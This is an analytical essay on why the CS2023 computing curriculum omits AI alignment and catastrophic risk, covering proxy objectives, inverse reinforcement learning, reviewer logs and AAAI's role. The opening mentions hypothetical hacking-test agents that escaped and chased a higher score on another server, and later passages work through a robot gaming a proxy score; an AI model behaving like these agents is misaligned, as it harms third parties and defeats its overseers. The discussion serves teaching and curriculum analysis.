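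She would also need to apply oversight at a much larger scale than in the loan office. If each of the 300 agents issues a command every ten seconds, they produce 108,000 commands an hour. A person who reads one command every five seconds would read 720 an hour, or 0.7% of them. The company would need software to block certain actions and raise an alarm about others, and a person with the authority to stop the whole test. This design uses ideas from Security and AI-SEP, all of which are CS Core. The required topics would help her less in explaining why the agents pursued a better score in a way that nobody wanted.

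## Alignment and catastrophic risk

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The escaped agents were misaligned because the company wanted to measure their hacking skills, but they went after a higher score on somebody else's server. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity. Some researchers link the two because they worry that a very capable system with the wrong goal could do damage that nobody can stop. Others find this far-fetched. The AI area of CS2023 does not name either subject at any level, although it includes several ideas that students would need to discuss them.

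### Searching for the words

The AI area takes up 22 pages of the final report by ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI. No word in those pages contains "safe", "align", "robust", "misuse", "catastroph" or "existential", so terms such as "safety" and "misalignment" are also absent. "Harm", "danger" and "risk" don't appear either.

Several of the words occur in other parts of the report with other meanings:

| Word | Where | What it refers to | Status |
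|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | Introduction to Knowledge Model | skill levels that loosely match a standard taxonomy of learning | no label |
| aligned | Principles and Processes | steering committee members who shared the project's vision | no label |
| safe | Data Management, preamble | storage of an institution's data | no label |
| safety | Operating Systems | title of the unit Protection and Safety | no label |
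| safety | Specialized Platform Development | robot platforms | KA Core |
| robustness | Systems Fundamentals | a criterion for designing computer systems | CS Core |

None of these uses concerns the goals of AI systems. Outside the AI area, CS2023 has a KA Core topic in Security, "Ethical operating boundaries" for AI, that comes closer to alignment than anything in the table.

ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI say that a good graduate must try to maximise the benefits of computing for society at large while preventing "harm to individuals". Read literally, this leaves out harm to society at large, though the omission may be accidental. The AI chapter's list of professional dispositions, the attitudes students should develop, is broader. The subcommittee wants students to be responsible because AI can affect "both individuals and large populations". This responsibility includes deciding when to apply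 AI techniques, which can include deciding not to apply them.

A word search misses ideas that the subcommittee expressed in other words, such as "unintended consequences". It can also produce false matches. In ACM's log of the October 2023 comments, the one match for "align" is a complaint that the draft was "non-aligned" with what students need to know. Nor can a word search show what is taught in classrooms, where a lecturer can raise alignment under any of several headings. The official report is the better source for repeating the search. In the copy of *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on Georgetown University's website, the searchable text lacks the letter "e" in places, so "intelligence" becomes "intllignc" and a search for "safety" could miss a real match.

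### The nearest topics

These topics come closest to alignment or catastrophic risk in the final text:

| Topic | Location | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based and utility-based agents | AI-Introduction: 5.b | CS Core |
| Economic, societal and ethical impact of AI | AI-Introduction: 6 | CS Core |
| Unintended consequences | AI-ML: 9.b | CS Core |
| Underspecified or ill-posed problems | AI-SEP: 1.a.i | CS Core |
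| Utility and decision making | AI-KRR: 8 | KA Core |
| Objective functions | AI-ML: 10.a | KA Core |
| Preferences and utility functions | AI-Probability: 3.a | Non-core |
| Learning from demonstration and inverse reinforcement learning | AI-ML: 30.f | Non-core |
| Philosophical issues | AI-Introduction: 10 | Non-core |

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and a utility-based agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Every graduate should hear of such agents, but only students who go on to the KA Core study utility itself, and the relation between utility functions and people's preferences is an optional topic. A graduate may therefore know that an agent maximises something without having considered who chose what it maximises or whether that was a good choice.

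The CS Core line on underspecified problems is the most useful of these topics for teaching alignment. If a bank asks only for a lending system "to reduce defaults", a system that lends to nobody meets the request. The line was added late, and nobody in the October 2023 log had asked for it. Since it comes under formulating an application, the subcommittee probably had ordinary project work in mind, such as a client with a vague request. The remedy in both cases is to find out what the client wants before building anything.

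CS2023 lists "unintended consequences" on the same line as the three kinds of bias. ACM's Alpha draft doesn't include the phrase and lists no topics under machine learning ethics. The phrase's placement suggests that it refers to harm from biased data, but the wording is broad enough to cover a system that does exactly what its designers specified and still causes harm.

The subcommittee probably meant "Philosophical issues" to cover the philosophy of mind, since the unit's learning outcomes include the Turing test and the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language. The topic has no subtopics, however, so a lecturer could spend the time on catastrophic risk. In ACM's Beta revision report, a reviewer asked for a learning outcome on each topic in the unit, including the ethical and philosophical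 ones. The subcommittee declined because one outcome may cover several topics, and the final outcomes for the unit still don't mention ethics.

### An agent that maximises the wrong thing

Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot and scores it by the number of deliveries it makes in an hour. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the hospital wants. The robot can use the main corridor or take a shortcut through the emergency department, where it gets in the way of people treating patients. The hospital would consider an hour of this as bad as losing 62 deliveries, but the score doesn't include that harm.

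| Action | Value by the proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 10 | 10 |
| Shortcut | 12 | −50 |

If $P(a)$ is the proxy value of action $a$, the robot chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(a)$$

and takes the shortcut. It gains 2 points on the proxy, and the hospital ends up 60 points worse off than if the robot had used the corridor. The robot has made no mistake in the usual sense. It predicted the deliveries correctly and planned its route well, and it would get top marks in a test that counted deliveries.

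A better planner can make harm more likely by considering more routes. Suppose each route the robot considers has a 1% chance of being like the shortcut and is otherwise like the corridor. If the robot considers $n$ routes, it will find at least one harmful route with probability $1-0.99^n$, and it will then take a harmful one because it scores higher.

| Routes considered | Chance of a harmful choice | Average proxy value | Average true value |
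|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 10% | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 63% | 11.3 | −28.0 |

A manager who watched only the score would see steady improvement. The result depends on harmful routes scoring higher than harmless ones. If the best-scoring routes were also the best for patients, a longer search would help patients too. How often real proxies behave like this score is an empirical question.

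Much of the worry about catastrophic risk rests on similar reasoning about a system far more capable than the robot. But for the harm to grow from a blocked emergency department to a disaster for society, the system would need influence over much more than a hospital, and people would have to overlook the problem or be unable to switch the system off. Researchers who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about these further conditions.

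The hospital could subtract a penalty for each hour the robot spends using the shortcut. Any penalty above 2 would make it choose the corridor, so the hospital doesn't need to know that the true harm is 62, but it does need to have thought of the emergency department. The penalty wouldn't stop the robot from saving time by holding the lifts.

Another approach is to make the robot unsure of its score. Suppose it believes with probability $p$ that the shortcut really is worth 12, and otherwise that it is worth −50. The shortcut then has the higher expected value only if

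$$12p - 50(1-p) > 10,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{60}{62} \approx 0.97$$

A robot that is less than 97% sure should use the corridor or ask someone, and asking is one way to include human oversight in the design. Students can do this calculation with what the two cores teach about decisions under uncertainty. Splitting the two KA Core hours for knowledge representation evenly among its topics gives "Utility and decision making" 24 minutes, enough for the whole example.

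### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The robot's designers might prefer not to write down the objective at all. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way: an analyst starts with someone's behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. In the hospital, the analyst could watch a porter who has done the deliveries for years:

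1. Choose the features that might matter to her, here the number of deliveries and whether she goes through the emergency department.
2. Write the reward as a formula with unknown weights. If $d$ is the number of deliveries in an hour, the reward is $d$ for the corridor and $d-w$ for the shortcut, where $w$ is the cost of disturbing the department.
3. Record her choices.
4. Find the value of $w$ that best explains them, on the assumption that she usually chooses what is best by her own reward.
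5. Give the finished reward to the robot, and let it plan its own routes.

The porter cares about the patients, so her own value of $w$ is 62. In an ordinary hour she chooses 10 deliveries by the corridor over 12 by the shortcut. If she never makes mistakes, this shows that $10 \ge 12-w$, so $w$ is at least 2, but it could be 62 or 1,000. To narrow the range, the analyst needs to observe hours when the shortcut is worth more. If urgent supplies make it worth 60 ordinary deliveries one day and she still refuses it, $w$ is at least 50. If it is worth 80 on another day and she takes it, $w$ is at most 70. Behaviour can reveal a good deal about what someone values, but the informative choices may be rare.

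People also make mistakes, so a common version of the method assumes that the porter chooses the better option more often than the worse one, without always doing so. For an ordinary hour this gives

$$P(\text{corridor})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(w-2)}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably she follows her own reward. If she uses the corridor nine times out of ten, then $\beta(w-2)=\ln 9\approx 2.2$. An analyst who assumes that $\beta$ is 1 gets a $w$ of about 4.2. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the same records give about 24. They can't show which is right, because someone who cares a little and chooses carefully can behave just like someone who cares a lot and is often distracted.

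On an ordinary day this makes no difference, since both robots would use the corridor. But suppose an urgent load makes the shortcut worth 30 and leaves the corridor at 10. By the porter's own reward, the shortcut is then worth −32. The robot with a $w$ of 4.2 values it at 25.8 and takes it, while the other values it at 6 and uses the corridor.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published some of the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, pointed out that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good. Analysts need extra assumptions to rule out such rewards.

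The analyst may also have left out the feature that matters. If the records don't show which rooms the porter passes through, the estimate may wrongly include a preference for wide corridors, and in another hospital the robot will drive down a wide corridor into the emergency department. The porter may also avoid the shortcut only because she believes the door is locked. Even a perfect estimate would describe what the porter wants, which may differ from what the patients or the hospital want. The robot will then maximise the estimate, so any error in it becomes a new proxy problem.

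The subcommittee lists inverse reinforcement learning together with learning from demonstration, in which a robot copies a task that a person shows it. This suggests that the subcommittee was interested in teaching skills to machines, and it does not connect the topic to alignment. A student would also need the Non-core topics on Markov decision processes, the mathematical model behind most reinforcement learning, before attempting a realistic example.

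Language models offer an easier introduction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward to the comparisons with much the same formula as the porter's. They then train the model to write answers that earn a high reward. If the raters can't check a long answer, they may prefer a confident mistake to an honest "I don't know". The AI area names ChatGPT but not this method, which a lecturer could explain under the KA Core topic on how large language models work.

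### What reviewers asked for

The three AI revision reports contain 37 comments (six on Alpha, 17 on Beta and 14 on Gamma). None is a request to cover alignment or catastrophic risk, though two requests on the Alpha draft came fairly close.

A reviewer asked for the knowledge unit (KU) Fundamental Issues to discuss collaboration, citing *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) by Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, and proposed a learning outcome on why collaboration is essential to future AI systems. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people can achieve results that are better for all of them. The subcommittee replied in ACM's Alpha revision report that the unit is a broad overview and that collaboration was "saved for other KUs". Those units, mainly Agents and Robotics, were electives at the time and are now Non-core.

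Aligning each AI system with its owner does not ensure that the systems will cooperate. Suppose two fishing companies each use an AI system to decide how much to catch. If both hold back, each company earns 10. If both overfish, each earns 4. If only one overfishes, it earns 13 and the other earns 1. Each company earns more by overfishing whatever the other does, so two systems that faithfully serve their owners will leave them with 4 each instead of 10. Game theory, which explains this result, is also Non-core. The reviewer did not mention any risk, so the refusal is not evidence that the subcommittee rejected AI safety as a subject.

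The other request was to add "inverse RL" to the advanced machine learning unit, with satellite imagery as an application. The subcommittee added inverse reinforcement learning but left out satellite imagery because computer vision already covers it. The log contains no reason for the request, and the reviewer may have noticed a gap in the list of methods.

Some reviewers of the Beta version wanted units on human-centred AI, which overlaps with alignment and usually means designing AI around people's needs and keeping them in control. According to ACM, the subcommittee thought existing units already covered most of the proposed ones.

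The lack of logged comments on alignment is weaker evidence than it looks. The logs cover only the main comments, so somebody may have raised the subject briefly. Few people also formally reviewed the AI area. ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI count no formal reviews of it at the Alpha stage and two at Beta, compared with ten over both stages for Software Development Fundamentals. These figures exclude informal feedback, which presumably produced the Alpha comments. The 2023 survey of educators could not easily supply the missing feedback, because it covered only topics already on the core list.

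The October 2023 consultation is more informative because it went to AAAI's general membership. Most of the logged comments were about ethics, and still none concerned alignment or catastrophic risk. A well-argued request could succeed at this stage, but nobody in the log made one for AI safety. One person who wanted constraint satisfaction in the core pointed out that it has its own chapter in two leading textbooks. The same person counted 53 papers with the term in their titles in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, against one for beam search, which was already in the KA Core. The subcommittee agreed to put constraint satisfaction in the KA Core and, as ACM reports, raised the KA Core hours for Search from four to six.

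### Possible reasons for the absence

No logged comment raised the subject, so the subcommittee never had to explain leaving it out. Any explanation must therefore be inferred from how the subcommittee handled other topics.

The small core is a good reason to keep alignment out of the CS Core, where adding ten minutes to one topic means taking them from another. It doesn't explain why alignment is also missing from the Non-core lists, which have no set hours. Those lists include tabu search (a method that avoids recently visited solutions) and, as an example under machine perception, the sense of smell. ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI ask readers to treat a topic's absence as "a choice of focus, not lack of value", but this refers to departments that skip optional topics on the list, not to topics missing from the list itself.

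Timing explains the absence of alignment from the early drafts better than its absence from the final one. The Alpha draft appeared four months before ChatGPT. Catastrophic risk was in the news by May 2023, between the Beta and Gamma drafts, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The subcommittee added autonomous weapons to Robotics after October 2023, so it also had time to add a line on alignment.

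The subcommittee may also have left out alignment because it preferred general topics, a preference that led it to refuse a list of ethical issues for each application area. At the Alpha stage, it rejected a planning method because existing topics already covered it, and it might have considered alignment covered by "ethics" or "oversight". But alignment is not especially specific, since it applies to any system with an objective, and the subcommittee did name individual tools such as LIME.

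Disagreement among researchers could also have made the subject unattractive, especially for a core that had to satisfy educators in many countries. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, though about two thirds thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. This disagreement is a reason not to teach students that catastrophe is likely, but it isn't much of a reason to leave out the debate, since the Robotics unit includes autonomous weapons and the effect of robots on jobs, which people also disagree about. The disagreement doesn't affect the proxy example, which doesn't depend on any forecast.

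### The Russell and Norvig comparison

The subcommittee must have known about the subject, because one of its eight members, Peter Norvig, wrote the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Stuart Russell. The fourth edition, published in 2020, introduces the problem of matching a machine's objective to human preferences in its opening chapter and has a chapter called "Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety of AI". The Alpha draft of the curriculum, which Norvig was working on two years later, did not mention the problem.

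This shows that the knowledge was available, but not that Norvig wanted the subject in the curriculum or that anyone overruled him. The two texts also have different purposes. The textbook has more than 1,000 pages, with room for ten on one subject without displacing anything else, whereas the AI area has 22 pages for the whole field.

According to a note under "Ethics for Machine Learning" in ACM's Alpha draft, machine learning ethics "differs substantially from general AI ethics discussions", with Russell and Norvig's book as the example. The note appears twice in the draft, once in the KA Core and once among the electives, but not in the final text. It does not mention safety, and the book's discussion of ethics covers much else, so it would be wrong to read the note as a rejection of AI safety.

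The subcommittee treated machine learning ethics and general AI ethics as separate subjects. It developed machine learning ethics around bias, privacy and fairness, and split general AI ethics between AI-SEP and Fundamental Issues. Alignment may have been left out because it was too general for a list about data and models and too technical for an overview of societal impact.

### Omission or restraint

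The case for restraint draws on the subcommittee's comments on other topics, chiefly that the two cores are minimal and that lecturers should consider recent advances for themselves. In a text meant to last ten years, a broad topic such as "unintended consequences" may age better than a term whose meaning researchers still dispute. Class time is also short. If fairness gets about ten minutes in the CS Core, a department could reasonably want to teach it properly before adding a risk that may never materialise.

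Nobody in the logs calls the absence of alignment an omission, but the structure of the curriculum supports that reading. The subcommittee included utility, underspecified problems and inverse reinforcement learning, but left lecturers to connect them. A lecturer who already knows about alignment, and so needs the guidelines least, can build a class from these topics. One who doesn't will probably teach utility as a formula and underspecified problems as a reason to talk to clients. Their students will probably never ask what happens when a capable agent maximises the wrong utility function.

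Leaving alignment out of the CS Core is defensible, because the subcommittee would have had to take time from another topic and had no request for the change to cite. Its omission from the optional lists is harder to defend. A Non-core line on choosing and checking an agent's objective, placed beside "Preferences and utility functions", would have required no teaching hours and would not have committed anyone to a view on human extinction.

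## What AAAI's involvement changed

AAAI is one of the main scientific societies for AI researchers, some of whom work on safety. It helped develop CS2023, but the curriculum still leaves out alignment. AAAI nominated two of the 17 steering committee members, one of whom chaired the AI subcommittee. In October 2023, the subcommittee asked for comments through AAAI's mailing lists.

### How AAAI joined

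Eaton and Epstein write that in 2020 ACM and IEEE-CS invited AAAI to take part because they recognised that people who develop and deploy AI must understand its potential and its impact. According to the project's website, ACM appointed a co-chair in January 2021 and IEEE-CS appointed another in March. In April the two co-chairs interviewed people who had answered a call for volunteers, and in June each member of the steering committee took charge of a knowledge area and assembled a committee for it.

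The final report lists eight of the 17 steering committee members under ACM, seven under IEEE-CS and two under AAAI, but these labels don't show who chose each member. The co-chairs selected nine from among volunteers. The IEEE-CS co-chair nominated three more, an ACM committee on community colleges nominated one, and AAAI, which had no co-chair, nominated two.

It had more influence over the AI area, because its nominees, Eric Eaton and Susan Epstein, both sat on the AI subcommittee and Eaton led it. The final text of *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the members and their employers:

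| Member | Employer | Other role in CS2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Eaton (chair) | University of Pennsylvania | AAAI representative |
| Zachary Dodds | Harvey Mudd College | |
| Susan L. Epstein | Hunter College and the Graduate Center, City University of New York | AAAI representative |
| Laura Hiatt | US Naval Research Laboratory | |
| Amruth N. Kumar | Ramapo College of New Jersey | ACM co-chair of the steering committee |
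| Peter Norvig | Google | |
| Meinolf Sellmann | GE Research | |
| Reid Simmons | Carnegie Mellon University | |

All eight worked in the United States, while the full task force had 94 members from 17 countries. The subcommittee also names four outside contributors, two of them based in Europe. The Beta draft listed only Claudia Schulz of Thomson Reuters, so the other three (Nate Derbinsky, Eugene Freuder and Ashok Goel) were added later.

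Kumar's presence makes it harder to isolate AAAI's contribution. He co-led the whole project and, as Aly and colleagues mention, had led the AI area in CS2013. Many AI academics also belong to AAAI. Norvig is a Fellow of the association, although he wasn't one of its nominees. If ACM and IEEE-CS had revised the curriculum without AAAI, they would probably still have appointed some of its members.

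### The October 2023 consultation

The subcommittee sent its request for comments to the general membership lists of AAAI and Educational Advances in Artificial Intelligence (EAAI), a symposium on AI teaching that AAAI holds with its annual conference. The AI area's drafts needed more readers because, by ACM's count, the task force had invited 11 formal reviewers for the Alpha and Beta versions and received only two reviews.

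Eaton and Epstein summarise the response as three complaints: that the draft shortchanged classical AI, that it looked archaic because it lacked modern deep learning, and that it put too little emphasis on ethics. They use these to show how widely opinions differed. The 14 entries in ACM's log of the main comments are less evenly spread:

| Subject | Entries | Accepted, at least in part | Change in the final text |
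|---|---|---|---|
| More emphasis on ethics in general | 1 | 1 | An extra hour for AI-SEP in each core, shared with generative models |
| Ethics in Fundamental Issues | 2 | 0 | None |
| Ethics in Machine Learning | 3 | 2 | Two KA Core topics and a learning outcome |
| Ethics in the AI-SEP learning outcomes | 1 | 0 | None |
| Ethics in Agents | 2 | 2 | Non-core topics and a clause in a learning outcome |
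| Ethics in Robotics | 1 | 1 | Non-core topics and a learning outcome |
| A curriculum centred on deep learning | 1 | 0 | None |
| How generative models work | 1 | 1 | KA Core material, within the extra hour for AI-SEP |
| Leaving basic graph search to algorithms courses | 1 | 0 | None |
| Constraint satisfaction | 1 | 1 | A KA Core topic, two hours and a learning outcome |
| Total | 14 | 8 | |

Ten of the 14 entries concern ethics, but most of the people who replied may not have cared mainly about ethics. The comments are anonymous, and one person could have written several. ACM's log for the Beta draft has 17 entries, although only two formal reviews had come in. A single entry can also represent several people. ACM describes the one on constraint satisfaction as a request from "multiple people" and quotes two of them. The 14 entries show what the subcommittee had to answer, but give little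 idea of what AAAI's members thought as a group.

It also conflicts with Eaton and Epstein's claim that the complaint about archaic content led to more coverage of deep learning and generative models. The log records no change in response to that complaint. The subcommittee attributes the new material on generative models to a different comment. None of its replies mentions the two KA Core hours that Machine Learning gained between the published Gamma draft and the final text.

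Those two hours may have come from an earlier request by a Beta reviewer, who wanted more emphasis on machine learning, especially deep learning. The subcommittee replied in ACM's Beta revision report that it had expanded both "with corresponding hours increases". Yet the Beta and Gamma drafts of *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on the project's website both give Machine Learning four hours in each core.

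AAAI's members probably read a slightly newer text than the Gamma draft on the website. One commenter counted 16 learning outcomes for Machine Learning, where the draft has 18. Another quoted an outcome for Fundamental Issues that begins with "enumerate", where the draft has "determine". The final text also has "enumerate", and its 17 Machine Learning outcomes are the commenter's 16 plus the one on ethics. The subcommittee had evidently kept editing before it wrote to AAAI's members, and it could have raised the Machine Learning hours then. If it did, the consultation didn't cause the increase.

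### Constraint satisfaction and ethics compared

The people who wanted constraint satisfaction made an unusually thorough case. One listed industrial uses, such as nurses' rosters, product configuration and assembly lines. Another, who counted paper titles to compare the subject with beam search, searched two journals and a large database:

| Publications searched | "Constraint satisfaction" | "Beam search" |
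|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence* | 53 | 1 |
| *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* | 12 | 1 |
| Everything in the ScienceDirect database | 310 | 71 |

The lead is 53 to 1 in the specialist journal but about 4 to 1 in the widest search, which the commenter called surprising. A count of titles also measures how much researchers publish under a name, which is a poor guide to what undergraduates need. Breadth-first search, which is rightly in the CS Core, would presumably do badly by the same test.

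A better argument in the same comment is that the basic idea is easy to teach and has many applications. Suppose a department has to schedule lectures A, B and C at 9, 10 or 11 o'clock, with A before B and B before C. With three possible times for each lecture, there are $3^3 = 27$ combinations. Backtrack search schedules one lecture at a time and undoes the latest choice when it gets stuck. Arc consistency, a way of shrinking the problem first, removes any time that leaves a neighbouring lecture with no permitted time:

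1. A can't be at 11, because B would have no later time, and B can't be at 9, because A would have no earlier one.
2. B can't be at 11 and C can't be at 9, for the same reasons.
3. B must therefore be at 10, which leaves only 9 for A and 11 for C.

Only one of the 27 combinations remains, and no search was needed. Larger problems usually need both techniques. The commenter proposed a similar learning outcome, in which students model a puzzle such as Sudoku, solve it by backtrack search and find out how much arc consistency reduces the work. The subcommittee adopted it almost word for word.

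It also gave Search two more KA Core hours, for constraint satisfaction. That was twice the average for the four existing topics, which had four hours between them. Search now has 11 core hours, including three shared with algorithms, and Machine Learning has 10. The change clearly favored classical AI, even though a Beta reviewer had wanted less search and the October critic had called the whole draft archaic.

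The ethics requests led to more changes but less new time, since the extra hour in each core of AI-SEP also had to cover generative models. The comparison looks different if only compulsory material counts, because every student must cover the extra CS Core hour for AI-SEP but can still graduate without studying constraint satisfaction. Both of the quoted advocates of constraint satisfaction wanted it in the CS Core.

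ACM's reply on constraint satisfaction begins with "Done" and gives no reasons, so it's unclear whether the publication counts persuaded anyone. Constraint satisfaction had one advantage over ethics, because the draft gave it no place in the core, while ethics was already in both cores. When a commenter asked for another line on ethics in a particular unit, the subcommittee could answer, and several times did, that students would meet the subject elsewhere. Precise wording sometimes helped. The proposed clause on ethical implications went into an Agents outcome much as the commenter had written it. But an equally precise request for a line on ethical issues in data failed, so wording alone can't explain the difference.

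### What AAAI can take credit for

The largest change to the AI area is that every student must now spend 16 hours on it, including the shared hours. Thirteen of the 16 were already in ACM's Alpha draft, which predates ChatGPT. By March 2023, the subcommittee had added two more, one for Machine Learning and one for AI-SEP. The release of ChatGPT could explain these two hours, because the Beta draft of *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* mentions ChatGPT and includes generative models in AI-SEP. The last hour followed the October consultation.

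AAAI's involvement and the general growth of AI could each explain the remaining 13 hours. The two are hard to separate because, according to Eaton and Epstein, AI's importance was the reason for inviting AAAI. ACM and IEEE-CS might have expanded the area without AAAI. Kumar's position statement in Aly and colleagues attributes the new emphasis to the progress of AI, public interest and the appearance of degrees in AI, and doesn't mention AAAI. The task force also had other evidence of demand, because in 2021 it surveyed 427 educators and 865 people in industry about the existing guidelines and the importance of different parts of the curriculum.

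The decision on those 13 hours came before the Alpha draft of July 2022. The task force had replaced the two tiers of CS2013 with the CS Core and KA Core, so every knowledge area had to sort its topics again. According to ACM, the committee for each area chose its core topics and estimated the hours. Eaton's position as chair may have mattered a great deal if the AI subcommittee could decide freely, but if the steering committee allotted the hours, AAAI held two of the 17 seats there.

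Minutes from the months before that draft could settle this, especially if they record who first proposed compulsory AI hours and whether anyone objected. Interviews with the co-chairs and AAAI's representatives would be the next best source, though each of them has some interest in how the events are described. Without minutes or interviews, it is reasonable to say that AAAI's representatives helped write the compulsory AI content, but not that AAAI was the reason it became compulsory.

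The case for crediting AAAI with the consultation and its results is much stronger. ACM could already reach AI researchers through its own special interest group, SIGAI. It announced the drafts to more than a dozen such groups, including SIGAI, in May and September 2022 and in March and September 2023. Constraint satisfaction was optional in the Alpha, Beta and Gamma drafts, and the logs for the first two contain no objections to this. Then the subcommittee wrote to AAAI's members, and several people objected. Some of them might have found the draft another way, since the website had a feedback form for each area, but given the order of events, the mailing probably prompted the objections.

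The extra CS Core hour for AI-SEP also came out of this consultation. AAAI deserves credit for putting the subcommittee in touch with the people who asked for more on ethics and generative models. Its members wrote as individuals, not on behalf of the association, and the subcommittee decided what to do. The demand wasn't limited to AAAI, since beta reviewers had already asked for separate units on ethics, which the subcommittee refused. The successful October comment asked for much less, and the subcommittee could provide it without reorganising anything.

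AAAI probably had little to do with the AI area having a societal unit, because the task force put similar units in most knowledge areas. The AI chapter's data science course draws on two of them, one from Data Management and one from Graphics and Interactive Techniques. This pattern doesn't explain why the AI unit, AI-SEP, has core hours, however, since the task force generally assigned such hours in the Society area. The subcommittee combined ethics with applications and generative models, which may have made the hours easier to justify. The minutes may also show whether AAAI's representatives pushed for this.

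AAAI did make one formal decision of its own, which was to endorse the final report. ACM/IEEE-CS/AAAI record that ACM endorsed it on 18 January 2024, IEEE-CS on 22 January and AAAI on 22 February. They don't explain why AAAI endorsed it a month after the others, and endorsing a whole report is weak evidence that AAAI's officers had looked closely at what the AI chapter left out.

### AAAI's own work on safety

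AAAI endorsed the curriculum during its annual conference in Vancouver, which had a special track for papers on safe, robust and responsible AI. The previous year's conference, in February 2023, had a special track on safe and robust AI. The Beta draft of the curriculum appeared the following month with neither word in its lists of AI topics, so AAAI's research programme and its curriculum work already differed in emphasis before the text was final.

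AAAI later introduced a special track on AI alignment at its 2025 conference and kept it for 2026. In March 2025 it published the report of its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, which has a chapter on AI ethics and safety. The panel treats ethical and safety risks as connected and urgent, citing AI-enabled cybercrime and autonomous weapons as examples.

CS2023 only partly matches these later positions. Its emphasis on ethics fits well, as does its recommendation in the Security area that every student learn how AI can help attackers. But autonomous weapons are a Non-core topic, and alignment is missing. The comparison is a little unfair to the curriculum, because a conference track exists to attract research papers and the panel was writing about research priorities. Neither is guidance on what to teach undergraduates, and a subject can be important in research long before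 it belongs in a compulsory course.

But the AI area also includes optional topics from current research, such as the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical tool for analysing how large neural networks train. The subcommittee was clearly willing to list specialised subjects when somebody thought of them. AAAI had enough researchers working on safety to fill a conference track, but its involvement gave them no automatic say in the curriculum. One of them would have had to answer the October mailing, or one of the eight subcommittee members would have had to bring up safety.

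## How the guidelines have been used and revised since 2024

Anyone who thinks CS2023 should cover AI safety can now propose it on ACM's website, without waiting for the task force to request proposals. The site has a page for each knowledge unit, with the unit's topics and a comment form. ACM promises on *AI-Introduction*, the page for Fundamental Issues, to review all comments at the end of the month and list the ones it accepts.

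### What acceptance means

An accepted comment does not change the current text. ACM lists it under the heading "Suggestions Accepted for consideration for the next Edition". The instructions below the list refer to comments "accepted for inclusion", which sounds firmer but may only mean inclusion in the list. If the next full revision comes after the usual ten years, a suggestion accepted in 2026 will have no effect until about 2033, and the next task force could still reject it.

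In July 2026, the page for Fundamental Issues had one accepted suggestion, "The role of GenAI in Society". ACM's page for the whole AI area, *Artificial Intelligence*, also had one, to increase the core hours for Machine Learning. ACM gives no author, date or reason for either suggestion.

Generative models and the societal impact of AI are already CS Core topics in AI-SEP, so the first suggestion would mainly bring them together at the start of the subject. It could lead to more teaching on misuse, such as fake videos, but its wording is very broad. Fundamental Issues has only two CS Core hours for six topics, and a seventh would reduce the average time per topic from 20 minutes to about 17 unless the next task force added hours.

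Lecturers could use the suggested extra hours for Machine Learning to teach either newer kinds of neural network or robustness topics such as distribution shift, since the suggestion doesn't specify a priority.

Neither suggestion is about safety. Robustness or alignment may have been proposed on the Machine Learning and AI-SEP pages, which are more natural places for them. The two lists also contain only accepted suggestions. The revision reports recorded refusals too, usually with reasons, which made arguments about the drafts easier to follow than those about the next edition.

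The final report from ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI exists in at least two versions. Both covers are dated January 2024, but one is also labeled "Version 2024-04-28". That cover doesn't list any changes, so anyone who needs the exact wording of a requirement should note which version it came from.

### How many universities follow the guidelines?

Little published evidence supports Eaton and Epstein's claim that universities around the world use the guidelines. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* that they could not find documentation of any university applying ACM's guidelines to its curriculum as a whole. They make this remark in their background section and don't describe a systematic search. A department can also use CS2023 as a checklist without publishing anything, so the remark is better evidence of poor documentation than of low uptake.

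Some departments may deliberately use only part of the guidelines. In a 2025 article cited by Muzny and colleagues, Holland-Minkley and colleagues write from the perspective of liberal arts colleges. They argue that no model curriculum can capture the variety of these colleges, and propose that a department first work out its own mission and then apply the guidelines to it. A survey that looked only for complete adoption would miss a college that did this.

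Muzny and colleagues' survey is the largest recent source on AI degrees in the United States. They collected web pages from 569 institutions that produced 86% of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. They used search tools and a language model to find the departments' websites, and people checked the results because about a third of the initial links were wrong. In April 2026, 249 of the institutions (44%) had at least one AI programme. The survey found 73 majors, up from 62 at the end of January, and 89 minors.

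Complete requirements were available for 66 of the majors and 87 of the minors. Of these majors, 92% require a general AI course and 77% a machine learning course. Only 25 majors (37.9%) and 21 minors (24.1%) require a course on responsible or ethical AI. Including the seven majors without usable pages would change the figure for majors little, to 44% if all seven required such a course or 34% if none did.

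A bigger problem is that counting ethics courses doesn't measure ethics teaching. The AI subcommittee wanted lecturers to teach ethics alongside the techniques. A department that did this well in its machine learning classes might have no separate ethics course, so its major would fall among the 62% that don't require one. But a course called "Responsible AI" counts even if it never covers robustness or human oversight. Muzny and colleagues sort courses into categories such as computer vision, robotics and reinforcement learning, but have no category for safety.

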